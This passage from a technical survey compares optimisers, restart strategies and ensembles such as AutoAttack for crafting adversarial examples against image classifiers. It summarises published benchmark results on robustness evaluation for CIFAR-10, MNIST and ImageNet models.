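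Adam's steps shrink further if a pixel's derivative keeps changing sign. If the derivative alternated between 1 and −1 for a long time, Adam's steps would settle at about 5% of α, while sign steps would stay at α. Adam can therefore settle near a peak without a separate step-size schedule.

Combining Adam with a sign step would remove this advantage. Dividing m by √v, which is positive, cannot change its sign, so the attack would move each pixel in the same direction and by the same amount as MI-FGSM. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2020) point this out in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks with Better Optimizer* and omit the sign function from their Adam attack. They scale the whole step to a chosen ℓ2 length and then clip each pixel to the ℓ∞ budget.

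### When momentum escapes a local maximum

Momentum can carry an attack past poor local maxima, which is the usual argument for using it, but whether it does depends on the attack's route. In the one-pixel example above, which has a non-adversarial peak at 0.4 and a valley floor at −0.2, plain sign steps of 0.18 from a start at 0 end up alternating between 0.36 and 0.54. With the same start and step size, MI-FGSM overshoots the peak and reaches 0.90, but by then the gradients pointing left have cancelled those pointing right. It then turns round, travels back to 0 and repeats this circuit forever, so momentum widens the area the attack visits but doesn't let it escape.

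If both attacks start at 1 instead, sign steps still get stuck at the peak, alternating between 0.46 and 0.28, but MI-FGSM now escapes. It accumulates four gradients pointing left before the first one pointing right. After three gradients pointing right, the sum still points left and the attack has reached −0.26, past the valley floor. From there the slope leads to the adversarial examples. Momentum can carry an attack across a valley if the climb before it was long enough, but the update rule doesn't check whether the far side is better.

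### Undefended models leave little room for improvement

Yin and colleagues compared the optimisers on 1,000 ImageNet images, all of which the tested networks classified correctly. The budget was 16 on the 0–255 scale, and each iterative attack took ten steps. These are the success rates for adversarial examples made on Inception-v3, an undefended network, and then tried on a second undefended network:

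| Attack | Inception-v3 (source) | Inception-v4 (transfer) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.2% | 32.1% |
| I-FGSM | 100.0% | 27.5% |
| PGD | 99.8% | 18.9% |
| MI-FGSM | 100.0% | 54.3% |
| Adam variant | 100.0% | 60.7% |

On three other undefended source networks, every iterative attack succeeded on at least 97.3% of the images. When Yin and colleagues varied the number of iterations from 1 to 20 and the budget from 1 to 30, the success curves of I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and the Adam variant on Inception-v3 overlapped throughout. Adversarial examples are so easy to find on this network that a better optimiser can barely raise the success rate. The large differences in the second column concern only transfer.

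*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, from December 2025, reports the same ceiling for a newer method, AdaMI. AdaMI takes the running sum m from MI-FGSM, keeps an average of its square, and divides one by the square root of the other:

v ← βv + (1 − β)m²,
x ← Π( x + α · m/√v ).

If β is 0, v equals m² and the step becomes α · sign(m), so AdaMI turns into MI-FGSM. With a larger β, v also depends on earlier values of m, so a pixel's step gets smaller when its own m shrinks. Adam instead averages the squared gradients. AdaMI's convergence proof, like that of MDCS, assumes a concave loss, so it does not cover trapping in local optima.

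On an undefended ResNet-34 with a budget of 8/255, PGD succeeded on 98.7% of 1,000 images, I-FGSM and APGD on 99.6%, and MI-FGSM and AdaMI on all of them. A harder task separated the methods. When a single perturbation had to fool three undefended networks at once, the attack followed the gradient of their averaged logits, and the success rates on each network were:

| Attack | Inception-v3 | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 |
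|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 91.9% | 84.4% | 80.1% |
| AdaGrad | 94.2% | 88.0% | 83.5% |
| MI-FGSM | 97.5% | 95.7% | 93.1% |
| AdaMI | 98.2% | 96.6% | 96.2% |

Momentum accounts for most of the improvement, and AdaMI adds between 0.7 and 3.1 points. Momentum may help because it suppresses reversals in a pixel's direction, which lets the attack use more of the budget in a short run. I-FGSM took ten steps of ε/10, so a pixel could reach the edge of its interval only if its derivative never changed sign. One reversal leaves it at 0.8ε or less. Escape from local maxima is also possible, but the step size suggests this simpler explanation. The FID on the ResNet-34 images supports it, since MI-FGSM changed the images' statistics far more than I-FGSM did, with a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 30.3 against 11.7.

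### Adam against defended models

A better search can strengthen an attack more when the model is defended. Qin and colleagues attacked their defended models with Adam and state that it consistently gave a stronger attack than sign steps, but they don't give numbers for a comparison in which only the optimiser differs.

Qin and colleagues' tables include two attacks that differ in several respects. One took 20 sign steps of ε/10, and the other took 200 Adam steps on the margin loss from each of 20 random starting points. Across 12 defended CIFAR-10 networks, robust accuracy was 0.9 to 4.0 points lower under the Adam attack. This difference is an upper limit on Adam's contribution, provided the extra steps and starting points did no harm. When Qin and colleagues kept Adam but attacked each wrong class in turn, robust accuracy fell by another 0.9 to 5.5 points.

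The step sizes also complicate the comparison. Qin and colleagues used α = 0.1 for the first 100 steps, 0.01 for the next 50 and 0.001 for the last 50. With a budget of 8/255, each pixel's interval is about 0.063 wide, so Adam's first step moves every pixel with a non-zero derivative to one end of its interval, as a large sign step would. Adam shortens later steps only for pixels whose derivatives are inconsistent across steps. The group found the decreasing schedule especially helpful on models with masked gradients. Some of the benefit credited to Adam may therefore come from combining very long early steps with short late ones, which APGD also does.

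### Conjugate gradients

A loss surface can rise steeply in one direction and gently in another, like the side of a long, narrow ridge. Steps that follow the gradient then zigzag across the ridge and make little progress along it. The conjugate gradient method addresses this problem by combining the current gradient with the previous search direction, in proportions that keep the new step from undoing the progress of the last one. On a concave quadratic surface with n variables, it reaches the top in at most n steps if each step is exactly the best length.

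Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, built an attack called Auto Conjugate Gradient (ACG) on this idea. If s is the search direction and y is the previous gradient minus the current one, ACG computes

β = −⟨g, y⟩ / ⟨s, y⟩,
s ← g + βs,
x ← Π( x + α · sign(s) ).

The first direction is the gradient, so for the pair of gradients above, s starts as (3, 1), and y is (3, 1) − (−1, 1) = (4, 0). This gives β = 4/12 = ⅓, and the new direction is (−1, 1) + ⅓(3, 1) = (0, 1.33). ACG therefore moves only the second pixel. The formula always makes the new direction perpendicular to y, the change in the gradient. Here only the first pixel's derivative changed, so the search continues along the second pixel, where the slope stayed the same.

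The guarantee for quadratic surfaces does not hold for ACG. Finding the best length for each step would take extra passes through the network, so ACG uses APGD's rule for halving the step size. It also takes the sign of s, and the resulting direction is usually no longer perpendicular to y. Unlike most conjugate gradient methods, ACG allows β to be negative.

Yamamura and colleagues compared ACG with APGD on 64 defended models from RobustBench (42 for CIFAR-10, 17 for CIFAR-100 and 5 for ImageNet). Both attacks used the margin loss, the usual ℓ∞ budgets, 100 iterations per run and up to five runs from different starting points. The success rates are shares of all test images, and images that the model misclassified before the attack count as successes.

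With five runs each, ACG had a higher success rate than APGD on 63 of the 64 models. A single run of ACG matched or beat five runs of APGD on about three quarters of the models. But most of ACG's gains were small. With five runs each, its median gain over APGD was 0.44 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.41 on CIFAR-100, where only one model had a gain above one point. The five ImageNet gains ranged from 0.24 to 0.96 points.

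ACG's largest gain over APGD was on a CIFAR-10 model trained by a method called MMA, which adapts the budget during training. Five runs of ACG succeeded on 55.77% of the images, compared with 49.67% for five runs of APGD, a gain of 6.10 points. The next largest gain on any model was 1.18 points. On the MMA model, one run of ACG reached 53.40% in about 7 minutes, while the five APGD runs took 22 minutes. ACG's main practical advantage is therefore that it reaches a given success rate with less computation.

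### Switching between wrong classes

The margin loss depends on the wrong class with the highest logit, which can change during the search. Each wrong class has its own loss surface, and the margin loss at any point is the highest of these surfaces. An attack can therefore get stuck at a local maximum for one wrong class even when the box contains an adversarial example for another.

Yamamura and colleagues recorded this class during attacks on the CIFAR-10 models. It changed at least once on 42.47% of images under ACG but on only 1.36% under APGD. On average, it changed 2.14 times per image under ACG and 0.02 times under APGD.

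At the end of the search, APGD and ACG ended on different classes for 6.18% of the images on which both attacks succeeded, and for 96.14% of those on which only ACG succeeded. This is strong evidence that APGD had been moving towards the wrong class on the images where only ACG succeeded, but these made up only 0.68% of all images. Across the whole test set, the two attacks ended on different classes for about 7% of images, so most of ACG's switching led back to the class that APGD had been moving towards from the start.

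### The Diversity Index

An attack can take long steps and still explore little, because it can jump back and forth between the same two places. Yamamura and colleagues defined the Diversity Index to measure how widely an attack explores. They take the last ten points of the search and join every pair whose ℓ2 distance is at most a threshold θ. They compute the clustering coefficient of this network, which is the proportion of connected triples (one point joined to two others) in which the other two are also joined. The coefficient is 1 if the points fall into separate, fully connected groups. The Diversity Index is 1 minus the coefficient, averaged over all values of θ from 0 to M, the largest distance between two points in the box.

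For example, suppose M = 2 and three points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 2. For θ below 1 there are no links, which counts as a coefficient of 1. For θ between 1 and 2, the middle point is linked to both ends, but the ends are not linked to each other. The triple is therefore unclosed, and the coefficient is 0. The index is the share of thresholds in this second range, which is 0.5. If the points are instead at 0, 0.1 and 2, the triple is unclosed only for θ between 1.9 and 2, and the index drops to 0.05.

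On the models with the largest differences in success, ACG had a higher index than APGD, especially while its steps were still long. To find out when this diversity matters, Yamamura and colleagues changed the update direction partway through attacks on the MMA model. These are the success rates with five runs:

| Direction at step size 2ε | Direction at shorter steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
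| Gradient | Gradient (APGD) | 49.67% |
| Gradient | Conjugate gradient | 50.85% |
| Conjugate gradient | Gradient | 55.77% |
| Conjugate gradient | Conjugate gradient (ACG) | 55.77% |

The whole advantage comes from the early iterations, when each step is long enough to cross the box. Once the steps are shorter, the choice of direction makes no difference to an attack that began with conjugate gradients. This fits the idea that the early search determines which peak the attack climbs. However, the MMA model is the least typical of the 64, so other models may not show the same pattern.

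Besides using a different direction, ACG takes the full step, whereas APGD averages each step with its previous move. Yamamura and colleagues found that ACG's points were further apart than APGD's and that projection cancelled less of its movement. Croce and Hein's experiments had already shown that full steps of 2ε without momentum could beat APGD on some defended models, even with the plain gradient. Some of ACG's gain could therefore come from dropping APGD's averaging rather than from the conjugate direction.

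### ReACG

*Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Yamamura, Oe and colleagues, 2024) reports a weakness in ACG. The average size of β was below 10 in some iterations but close to 500 in others. When β is that large, the old direction dominates the update s ← g + βs, and the new gradient g has almost no effect on the search direction.

The revised attack, Rescaling-ACG (ReACG), checks whether the absolute value of β exceeds the average ratio between the entries of the gradient and those of the previous direction. If it does, ReACG recalculates β after scaling each gradient to length 1, and keeps the new value if it is smaller in absolute value. ReACG also changes the checkpoints at which it reconsiders the step size. An automated search on five CIFAR-10 models placed the first checkpoint after 43% of the iterations, compared with 22% in APGD and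 ACG, so the phase of long steps lasts almost twice as long.

The group compared APGD, ACG and ReACG on 30 defended models, ten each for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, using single runs of 100 iterations. ReACG left the lowest robust accuracy on 25 models with the margin loss and on 28 with the DLR loss. It typically lowered robust accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points more than ACG did. With the margin loss, APGD was the strongest attack on three models, all of which combine two networks. On one of them, robust accuracy was 69.42% under APGD, 69.78% under ACG and 70.10% under ReACG.

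Testing the two changes separately shows how small these differences are. On one CIFAR-10 model, ACG with the margin loss left 71.25% robust accuracy. Rescaling alone lowered this to 71.22%, the new checkpoints alone to 71.23%, and both together to 71.17%, a total improvement of 8 images out of 10,000.

The ranking also depends on the length of the run. On typical CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, ReACG was ahead up to about 200 iterations, but ACG was ahead at 400 or more. On ImageNet models, ReACG stayed ahead at every length tested. The new checkpoints may contribute to the reversal on the CIFAR models, because they were tuned on runs of fixed length.

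### Frank-Wolfe steps

The Frank-Wolfe method, which dates from 1956, keeps the perturbation within the budget without projecting it. At each iteration, it finds the permitted perturbation that would be best if the loss were linear and moves part of the way there. Under an ℓ∞ budget, this target is a corner of the box, and the update is

δ ← (1 − γ)δ + γ · ε · sign(g),

where γ is between 0 and 1. The new perturbation lies on a straight line between two permitted ones, so it cannot leave the box.

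Like a sign step, the update uses only the sign of each derivative, but the distance a pixel moves depends on its position. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.25, a pixel at −0.1 with a positive derivative moves by 0.05, a quarter of the way to its upper limit, while one at 0.06 moves by only 0.01. If the loss were linear, moving all the way to the corner would raise it by exactly c, the measure Wang and colleagues use to judge convergence. In optimisation theory, c is known as the Frank-Wolfe gap.

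Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2018) turned the method into an attack in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks*. They wanted to avoid PGD's tendency to finish on or near the edge of the budget, which makes perturbations larger than necessary. They proved that the attack converges at a rate of O(1/√T) over T iterations to a point where c is zero, though that point may still be a poor local maximum. They also reported better results than PGD and their other baselines on MNIST and ImageNet, but producing smaller perturbations is different from succeeding more often at a fixed budget.

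On the one-pixel curve, Frank-Wolfe, like PGD, depends on long early steps. With a constant γ of 0.1, an attack starting from 0 climbs to the peak at 0.4 and stays trapped near it. A common schedule that sets γ to 1, ⅔, ½ and then ⅖ takes the attack to 1, −0.33, −0.67 and then −0.80, where it succeeds.

### How much of an advantage comes from the optimiser

Most of these comparisons come from the designers of a new attack, who also chose the models, the loss and the settings. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested existing attacks under common conditions. It ran 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' original designers, with their default settings on five CIFAR-10 models. A selection of them also ran on four ImageNet models. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per image. For attacks with a fixed perturbation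 budget, such as PGD, the benchmark searched for the smallest budget at which they succeeded.

The benchmark's optimality score, like the one Scionis and colleagues used, compares an attack's curve of robust accuracy against budget with the curve for the best distances that any attack found. If ε₀ is the budget at which the best curve reaches zero, the score on a model is the ratio of two areas between 0 and ε₀:

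score = (area above the attack's curve) / (area above the best curve).

Both areas stop at the level of the clean accuracy. The final ranking averages the score over all models.

For example, suppose a model classifies two images correctly and the best known distances are 2 and 4, so ε₀ is 4. If an attack finds distances of 3 and 4, these are 1 and 0 below ε₀, while the best known distances are 2 and 0 below it, so the score is ½. The harder image contributes nothing to either sum. Images with distant adversarial examples generally have little influence on the score, although these may be the images where attacks get trapped. One unusually robust image also raises ε₀, which brings every other image's contribution closer to a perfect score. Attacks with similar high scores can therefore differ meaningfully on hard images.

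Under the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, the highest scores were 97.6% for a version of APGD that attacks several target classes and 97.5% for ordinary APGD. BIM, which uses plain sign steps, came third with 94.6%. On ImageNet, the top five attacks scored between 97.0% and 99.2%, and BIM was among them with 98.0%.

The differences between attacks depended on the model. These are some of the ℓ∞ scores on two CIFAR-10 models, one with adversarial training and one with a defence that masks its gradients:

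| Attack and implementation | Adversarial training | Masked gradients |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, several target classes (original) | 99.8% | 94.7% |
| APGD (AdvLib) | 98.7% | 95.8% |
| Fast minimum-norm attack (original) | 98.7% | 81.1% |
| Fast adaptive boundary attack (AdvLib) | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| BIM (Foolbox) | 98.0% | 83.5% |
| PGD (AdvLib) | 95.9% | 81.9% |

All six attacks are within 4 points of each other on the model with adversarial training. On the masked model, APGD and the plain sign-step attacks differ by more than 10 points, and one otherwise strong attack fails almost completely.

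Cinà and colleagues also looked for features that the best attacks share. Nearly all normalise the gradient or take its sign, which separates step length from gradient size. All the top-ranked attacks change their step size during the search, but only a few use momentum or Adam. Because the study compares complete attacks that differ in many ways, these observations do not measure the effect of any one feature. Still, they do not support the view that a strong attack mainly requires a more sophisticated optimiser.

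Differences between implementations of the same attack were often larger than those between optimisers. On the undefended CIFAR-10 model, five libraries' versions of ℓ∞ PGD scored between 77.4% and 96.9%, with AdvLib highest. On the adversarially trained model, ℓ2 PGD scores ranged from 29.4% to 94.9%, with AdvLib lowest.

Cinà and colleagues traced some of these gaps to the number of starting points. Under the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in its original version but 25.6% in the ART library. ART uses five random starting points by default, and the original uses one. Restarts normally strengthen an attack, but here the extra runs used up the allowed passes before the search could try smaller perturbation budgets.

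They suggest that the choice of loss explains another gap. On ImageNet under the ℓ∞ norm, the original APGD scored 39.1% with cross-entropy, and AdvLib's version scored 97.0% with the DLR loss. Both use the same step rule, so the optimiser cannot explain the 57.9-point difference. The loss may not fully explain it either. In Croce and Hein's tests at a fixed budget, APGD with cross-entropy came within 3.3 points of AutoAttack on an ImageNet model, and on AttackBench's CIFAR-10 models the original version did slightly better than AdvLib's. Something else in the code, or in how it interacts with the search for the smallest budget, probably contributes.

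A gain of 0.4 points from a new optimiser is credible only if everything else stays the same. ACG's comparison with APGD mostly meets this standard because both attacks used the same loss, number of iterations and rule for halving the step size. The results were also consistent across 63 models, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. AttackBench has no entries for MI-FGSM, ACG, ReACG or Frank-Wolfe, so it provides no independent check on their reported advantages.

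### Tuning the loss, optimiser and schedule together

If the best combination differs between models, a program can search for it. Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) did this in *HO-FMN*, which builds on the fast minimum-norm attack. That attack follows the gradient within a perturbation budget, which it shrinks when the current point is adversarial and enlarges when the point is not. The original version fixes the loss, optimiser and step-size schedule in advance. HO-FMN automatically tunes all three, along with their numerical parameters, for the model under attack.

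Mura and colleagues re-evaluated 12 defended models and found smaller adversarial perturbations than the standard attack did. Their method searches for the smallest adversarial perturbation, so one evaluation also gives robust accuracy at every perturbation budget. However, the improvement comes from a tuned combination of optimiser and other settings, so the result does not isolate the optimiser's contribution. Measuring that would require a second search that keeps the optimiser fixed and uses the same amount of computation to tune the other settings.

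## Starting points, target classes and wider search

Each run of an attack ends at a single point, which may be a poor local maximum, whatever optimiser the attack uses. The simplest remedy is to run the attack again from a different starting point. Attackers can also choose starting points more carefully, aim each run at a different wrong class, smooth the loss surface, or add attacks that search differently.

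### The arithmetic of restarts

In the one-pixel example, small steps lead to an adversarial example from any start to the left of the valley floor at −0.2. The starts that lead to a given peak form its basin. The basin of the peak at −1 covers 0.8 of the 2 units between −1 and 1, so a uniformly random start succeeds with probability 0.4. At least one of five independent random starts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

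If the useful basins fill a share p of the box, at least one of R restarts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴿ. When p is small, a 95% chance of success takes about 3/p restarts. In high dimensions, p can be tiny even if a basin is wide along every pixel. A basin that spans 99% of each pixel's interval fills 0.99⁷⁸⁴ of the box around an MNIST image, or about 1 part in 2,600. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, the share is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴, and no realistic number of restarts would find the basin.

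Real basins are not box-shaped, and some are large enough for random starts to hit, as an attack with 10,000 restarts showed on the MNIST model with clean logit pairing. But the chance p that a restart succeeds differs from image to image, which makes success rates hard to interpret. Suppose p is 0.4 for half of the images and 0.001 for the rest. Twenty restarts find adversarial examples for almost all of the first half but only 2% of the second, so the success rate appears to level off at about 50% even though every image has an adversarial example.

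### Starts chosen for diverse outputs

Random changes to the pixels barely change the network's output, because their effects mostly cancel. For a linear logit with 3,072 weights of size 1, uniform noise within the budget ε typically shifts the logit by about 32ε, while a sign step of size ε shifts it by 3,072ε. Random starts may therefore be far apart in the box but have almost identical logits.

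Tashiro, Song and Ermon (2020), in *Diversity Can Be Transferred*, choose starts that differ in their logits instead. Their method, output-diversified initialisation (ODI), works as follows:

1. Draw a random weight between −1 and 1 for each class.
2. Take two sign steps that raise the weighted sum of the logits, projecting back into the budget after each.
3. Run PGD on the usual loss from the resulting point.
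4. Draw new weights for the next restart.

On a defended CIFAR-10 model, the average distance between the logits of two starting points was 0.38 with uniform noise and 6.41 with ODI. Two ordinary PGD steps gave only 0.43, so ODI's random weights account for the diversity.

Tashiro and colleagues gave PGD two fewer steps when it used ODI, so both versions computed the same number of gradients. They ran each version with 20 restarts on three defended models. They also tested the Carlini and Wagner attack with ten restarts and measured the mean ℓ2 distance of the closest adversarial examples.

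| Model | Robust accuracy, PGD | With ODI | Distance, Carlini and Wagner | With ODI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.31% | 90.21% | 2.27 | 2.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.06% | 44.45% | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet | 43.5% | 42.3% | 1.58 | 1.32 |

The CIFAR-10 result took 400 gradient computations per image. A carefully tuned PGD attack that used 180,000 had reduced the same model's accuracy to 44.51%, so better starting points saved a great deal of computation. On MNIST, they made almost no difference. Tashiro and colleagues suggest that ODI helps more when the network is more non-linear, but they changed the network and dataset together, so the comparison cannot separate the network's effect from the dataset's.

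### One run for each wrong class

The margin loss uses only the highest wrong logit, so it can lead an attack away from a perturbation that would succeed. This can happen even with a linear classifier that has one pixel, three classes and a budget of 1. Suppose that, under a perturbation δ, the first wrong logit minus the correct logit is −0.3 + 0.2δ, and the second wrong logit minus the correct logit is −0.3 − 0.5δ. The margin loss is the larger of these differences, so it rises in both directions from δ = 0. An attack that starts at a positive δ ends at 1 with a loss of −0.1 and fails, while one that starts at a negative δ ends at −1 with a loss of 0.2 and succeeds. With two uniformly random starts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 75%.

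*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) uses an example of this form to motivate the MultiTargeted attack. Each restart picks a different wrong class t and maximises Z(x)ₜ − Z(x)_y, where y is the correct class. In the example, the run for the second wrong class always moves left, so two restarts are always enough for the attack to succeed.

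Gowal and colleagues prove that the best of the targeted runs reaches the global maximum of the margin loss on every linear classifier, provided that the attack makes at least one run per wrong class and the permitted perturbations form a convex set, such as a box. The difference between any two logits of a linear classifier is itself linear, so gradient ascent on it cannot get trapped. The researchers also generated a million random three-class linear classifiers. Where an adversarial example existed, PGD with two restarts found one in 96.16% of cases, but in only 92.39% when just one wrong class was reachable. An attack can reach fewer wrong classes on a better classifier, so targeted runs should matter most on good classifiers.

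The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, and Gowal and colleagues constructed cases in which ordinary PGD does better than MultiTargeted. In practice, which attack was stronger depended on the model. With equal computation, MultiTargeted reduced the CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues to 44.03% robust accuracy, compared with 44.51% for tuned PGD. On their MNIST model, MultiTargeted was slightly weaker, leaving 88.36% robust accuracy compared with 88.21% for tuned PGD.

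Croce and Hein found a similar split with APGD. They compared five restarts on the DLR loss with nine targeted runs, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The targeted runs lowered accuracy further on 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The median difference on the 24 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255 was 2.75 points, and accuracy on one ImageNet model was 27.7% under the targeted runs, compared with 32.0% under the restarts. On MNIST, the targeted runs were weaker on six of nine models. Nine runs take 1.8 times as much computation as five, and the targeted loss has a different denominator, so the choice of class does not explain the whole gain. But extra computation alone would not explain why the targeted runs were weaker on most MNIST models.

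Each ImageNet image has 999 wrong classes, so running a targeted attack towards every one is rarely practical. Targeting only the highest-scoring wrong classes reduces the computation, but it can miss a class that starts with a low score and has an adversarial example within the perturbation budget.

### Gradients averaged over nearby points

An attack can also ignore small peaks by averaging the gradient over a window around the current point, which gives the slope of a smoothed loss. At 0 on the one-pixel curve, the average slope over a window reaching 0.3 to each side still points right, towards the trap. If the window reaches more than about 0.55 to each side, the average slope points left because the window includes the higher ground beyond the valley.

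The drawback of averaging many gradients is the extra computation. In preliminary MNIST tests in *Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), success kept rising until each step averaged about 500 gradients. The paper's method computes only one gradient per step, at the current image plus random noise, and stores it. It then moves along the sign of a weighted average of all the stored gradients, with less weight on those from distant points. The attack adjusts the amount of noise for each image as it runs.

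Schwinn and colleagues allowed this attack and PGD 2,000 model evaluations per image and tuned how each attack split them between steps and restarts. PGD did best with runs of 20 to 400 steps, and the averaged version did best with five runs of 400 steps. The table shows robust accuracy on 1,000 test images, first under PGD and then under the averaged version. Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing, and TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

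| Defence | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with single steps | 88.8% → 85.0% | 60.4% → 58.4% | 43.4% → 37.0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 92.4% → 90.1% | 70.0% → 67.6% | 48.4% → 47.0% |
| TRADES | 91.2% → 89.9% | not tested | 59.3% → 58.0% |
| Restricted hidden space | not tested | not tested | 27.1% → 0.0% |

Averaging helped most on rough loss surfaces. It raised the success rate by 21.4 points on a network whose loss had spikes and near-zero gradients around the image, but by only 0.2 points on a smoother one. Averaging therefore works partly by countering gradient masking, and its benefit is a point or two on models with smoother loss surfaces.

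The same experiments also tested ODI independently. Adding it to PGD lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.0 points on the CIFAR-10 models and by at most 0.2 points on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, much as Tashiro and colleagues had found. Combining ODI with averaged gradients lowered the accuracy of the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks to 44.8%, further than either method did alone.

### AutoAttack: combining different searches

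All of these methods follow some version of the gradient of a loss at a fixed budget, so one image can defeat them all for the same reason. AutoAttack combines attacks that are likely to fail for different reasons. Croce and Hein chose four components:

- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, with one run of 100 iterations.
- APGD on the targeted DLR loss, with 100 iterations for each of nine wrong classes.
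- FAB (fast adaptive boundary), a minimum-distance attack, also with 100 iterations for each of nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes, keeps those that help, and uses no gradient. It makes one run of 5,000 queries.

An image that survives all four costs about 9,700 forward and backward passes.

FAB replaces the boundary between the correct class and the target class with a flat approximation. It projects both the current point and the original image onto this approximation and moves to a weighted average of the two projections. Whenever the result is adversarial, FAB moves a tenth of the way back towards the original image before continuing, so it follows the boundary while getting closer to the image. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* compares it with PGD using 100 restarts and an equal number of passes. Averaged over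 six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models at five budgets each, accuracy under the ℓ∞ norm was 45.47% with FAB and 46.07% with PGD. Under the ℓ2 norm the gap was much wider, at 35.57% against 44.94%, partly because PGD fails on an MNIST model with masked gradients. On a reduced version of ImageNet, PGD was slightly ahead under both norms.

The components differ most on unusual models. The table below gives robust accuracies. Its last row is for a network that keeps only the largest activations in each layer, which makes its loss surface jagged.

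| Model | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
| Adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training, ImageNet | 31.0% | 27.7% | 28.4% | 46.8% | 27.6% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 69.62% | 29.73% | 29.10% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
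| Largest activations only, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

On the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models with standard adversarial training, targeted APGD alone is nearly as strong as the full ensemble. On the bilateral model, targeted APGD and FAB score about the same, but the ensemble is more than 2 points stronger than either because its attacks succeed on different images.

On eight of the nine MNIST models, Square Attack surprisingly left accuracy 0.6 to 5.6 points lower than the best gradient attack in the ensemble did. It therefore found adversarial examples that those attacks had missed within the same budget. More restarts can close the gap, but they take a lot of computation. Tuned PGD needed up to 1.8 million gradients per image to bring the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues down to 88.21% accuracy.

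Croce and Hein estimated that AutoAttack takes about as much computation as the average original evaluation of the defences they tested. Many of those evaluations used PGD, but Croce and Hein did not compare AutoAttack with plain PGD using equal computation. AutoAttack reduced accuracy further than the original evaluations had on 48 of 49 models, by more than 10 points on 13 of them. On the remaining model, it came within 0.03 points of an attack that had used 180 restarts of 200 iterations.

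AutoAttack was still RobustBench's standard tool in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Researchers often trim it to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) dropped FAB and cut the iterations from 100 to 40, which gave accuracies about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. This difference is acceptable for ranking models under one protocol, but it is as large as many of the gains reported for new attacks.

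No fixed combination is best everywhere. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) recombined the losses, optimisers, random restarts and other components of well-known attacks into 576 attacks. Across seven datasets, the ranking of these attacks depended strongly on the data, whether the model was adversarially trained, and what the attacker was allowed to do. The small groups of minimum-distance attacks that Scionis and colleagues assembled also scored higher with more queries. On the 13 models not used for selection, their scores ranged from 92.5% to 99.4% with 4,000 queries and from 98.1% to 99.8% with 12,000.

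### Searching with a population

Global optimisation methods are designed to avoid local optima. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate perturbations, combines and mutates them, and favours the better ones, so it can explore several basins at once.

Zarzecki and Arabas (2026), in *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, tested seven such methods in August 2026 on an undefended CIFAR-10 network and an undefended ImageNet network. Each method had a population of 500 and up to 500 rounds, or 250,000 model evaluations per run, and saw only the class probabilities. The best success rates on correctly classified images were:

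| ℓ∞ budget | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | a few per cent | 0% |
| 0.1 | 81.8% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 97.4% | 100% |

These results are weak for undefended networks, which gradient attacks break almost every time at budgets of 0.016 to 0.031. The study has no gradient attack as a baseline. Its success rates are multiples of 1/77 and 1/20, which suggests that it used 77 CIFAR-10 images and 20 ImageNet images.

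The objective also subtracted a penalty for large perturbations. When Zarzecki and Arabas set this penalty to zero, the adversarial example was already in the random initial population in almost every successful run, and the hundreds of rounds that followed rarely added another success. With a moderate penalty, later rounds did add successes.

They also argue that the problem has many local optima, because a simple local search ended at different perturbations from different random seeds. Their search changes random pixels until the model misclassifies the image, then shrinks each change as far as it can. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the search would reach different end points even on a linear classifier, whose loss has no local optima to get stuck in. Many different combinations of pixel changes can move an image across a linear decision boundary.

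Population search makes more sense where gradients are unavailable or the constraints are awkward. The survey *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (October 2026) identifies its main use as problems in which a valid change must respect the meaning, structure or function of the input. Methods that combine population search with gradients are rarer. One of them, *MoCo-EA* (2026), combines two parent adversarial perturbations by joining them with a curve and using gradients to shape it. A curve can avoid the dip in loss that Mądry and colleagues saw on straight lines between local maxima. But a method that starts from known adversarial examples is better suited to finding more of them than to finding the first one for an image on which every attack has failed.

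### Single attacks that rival the ensemble

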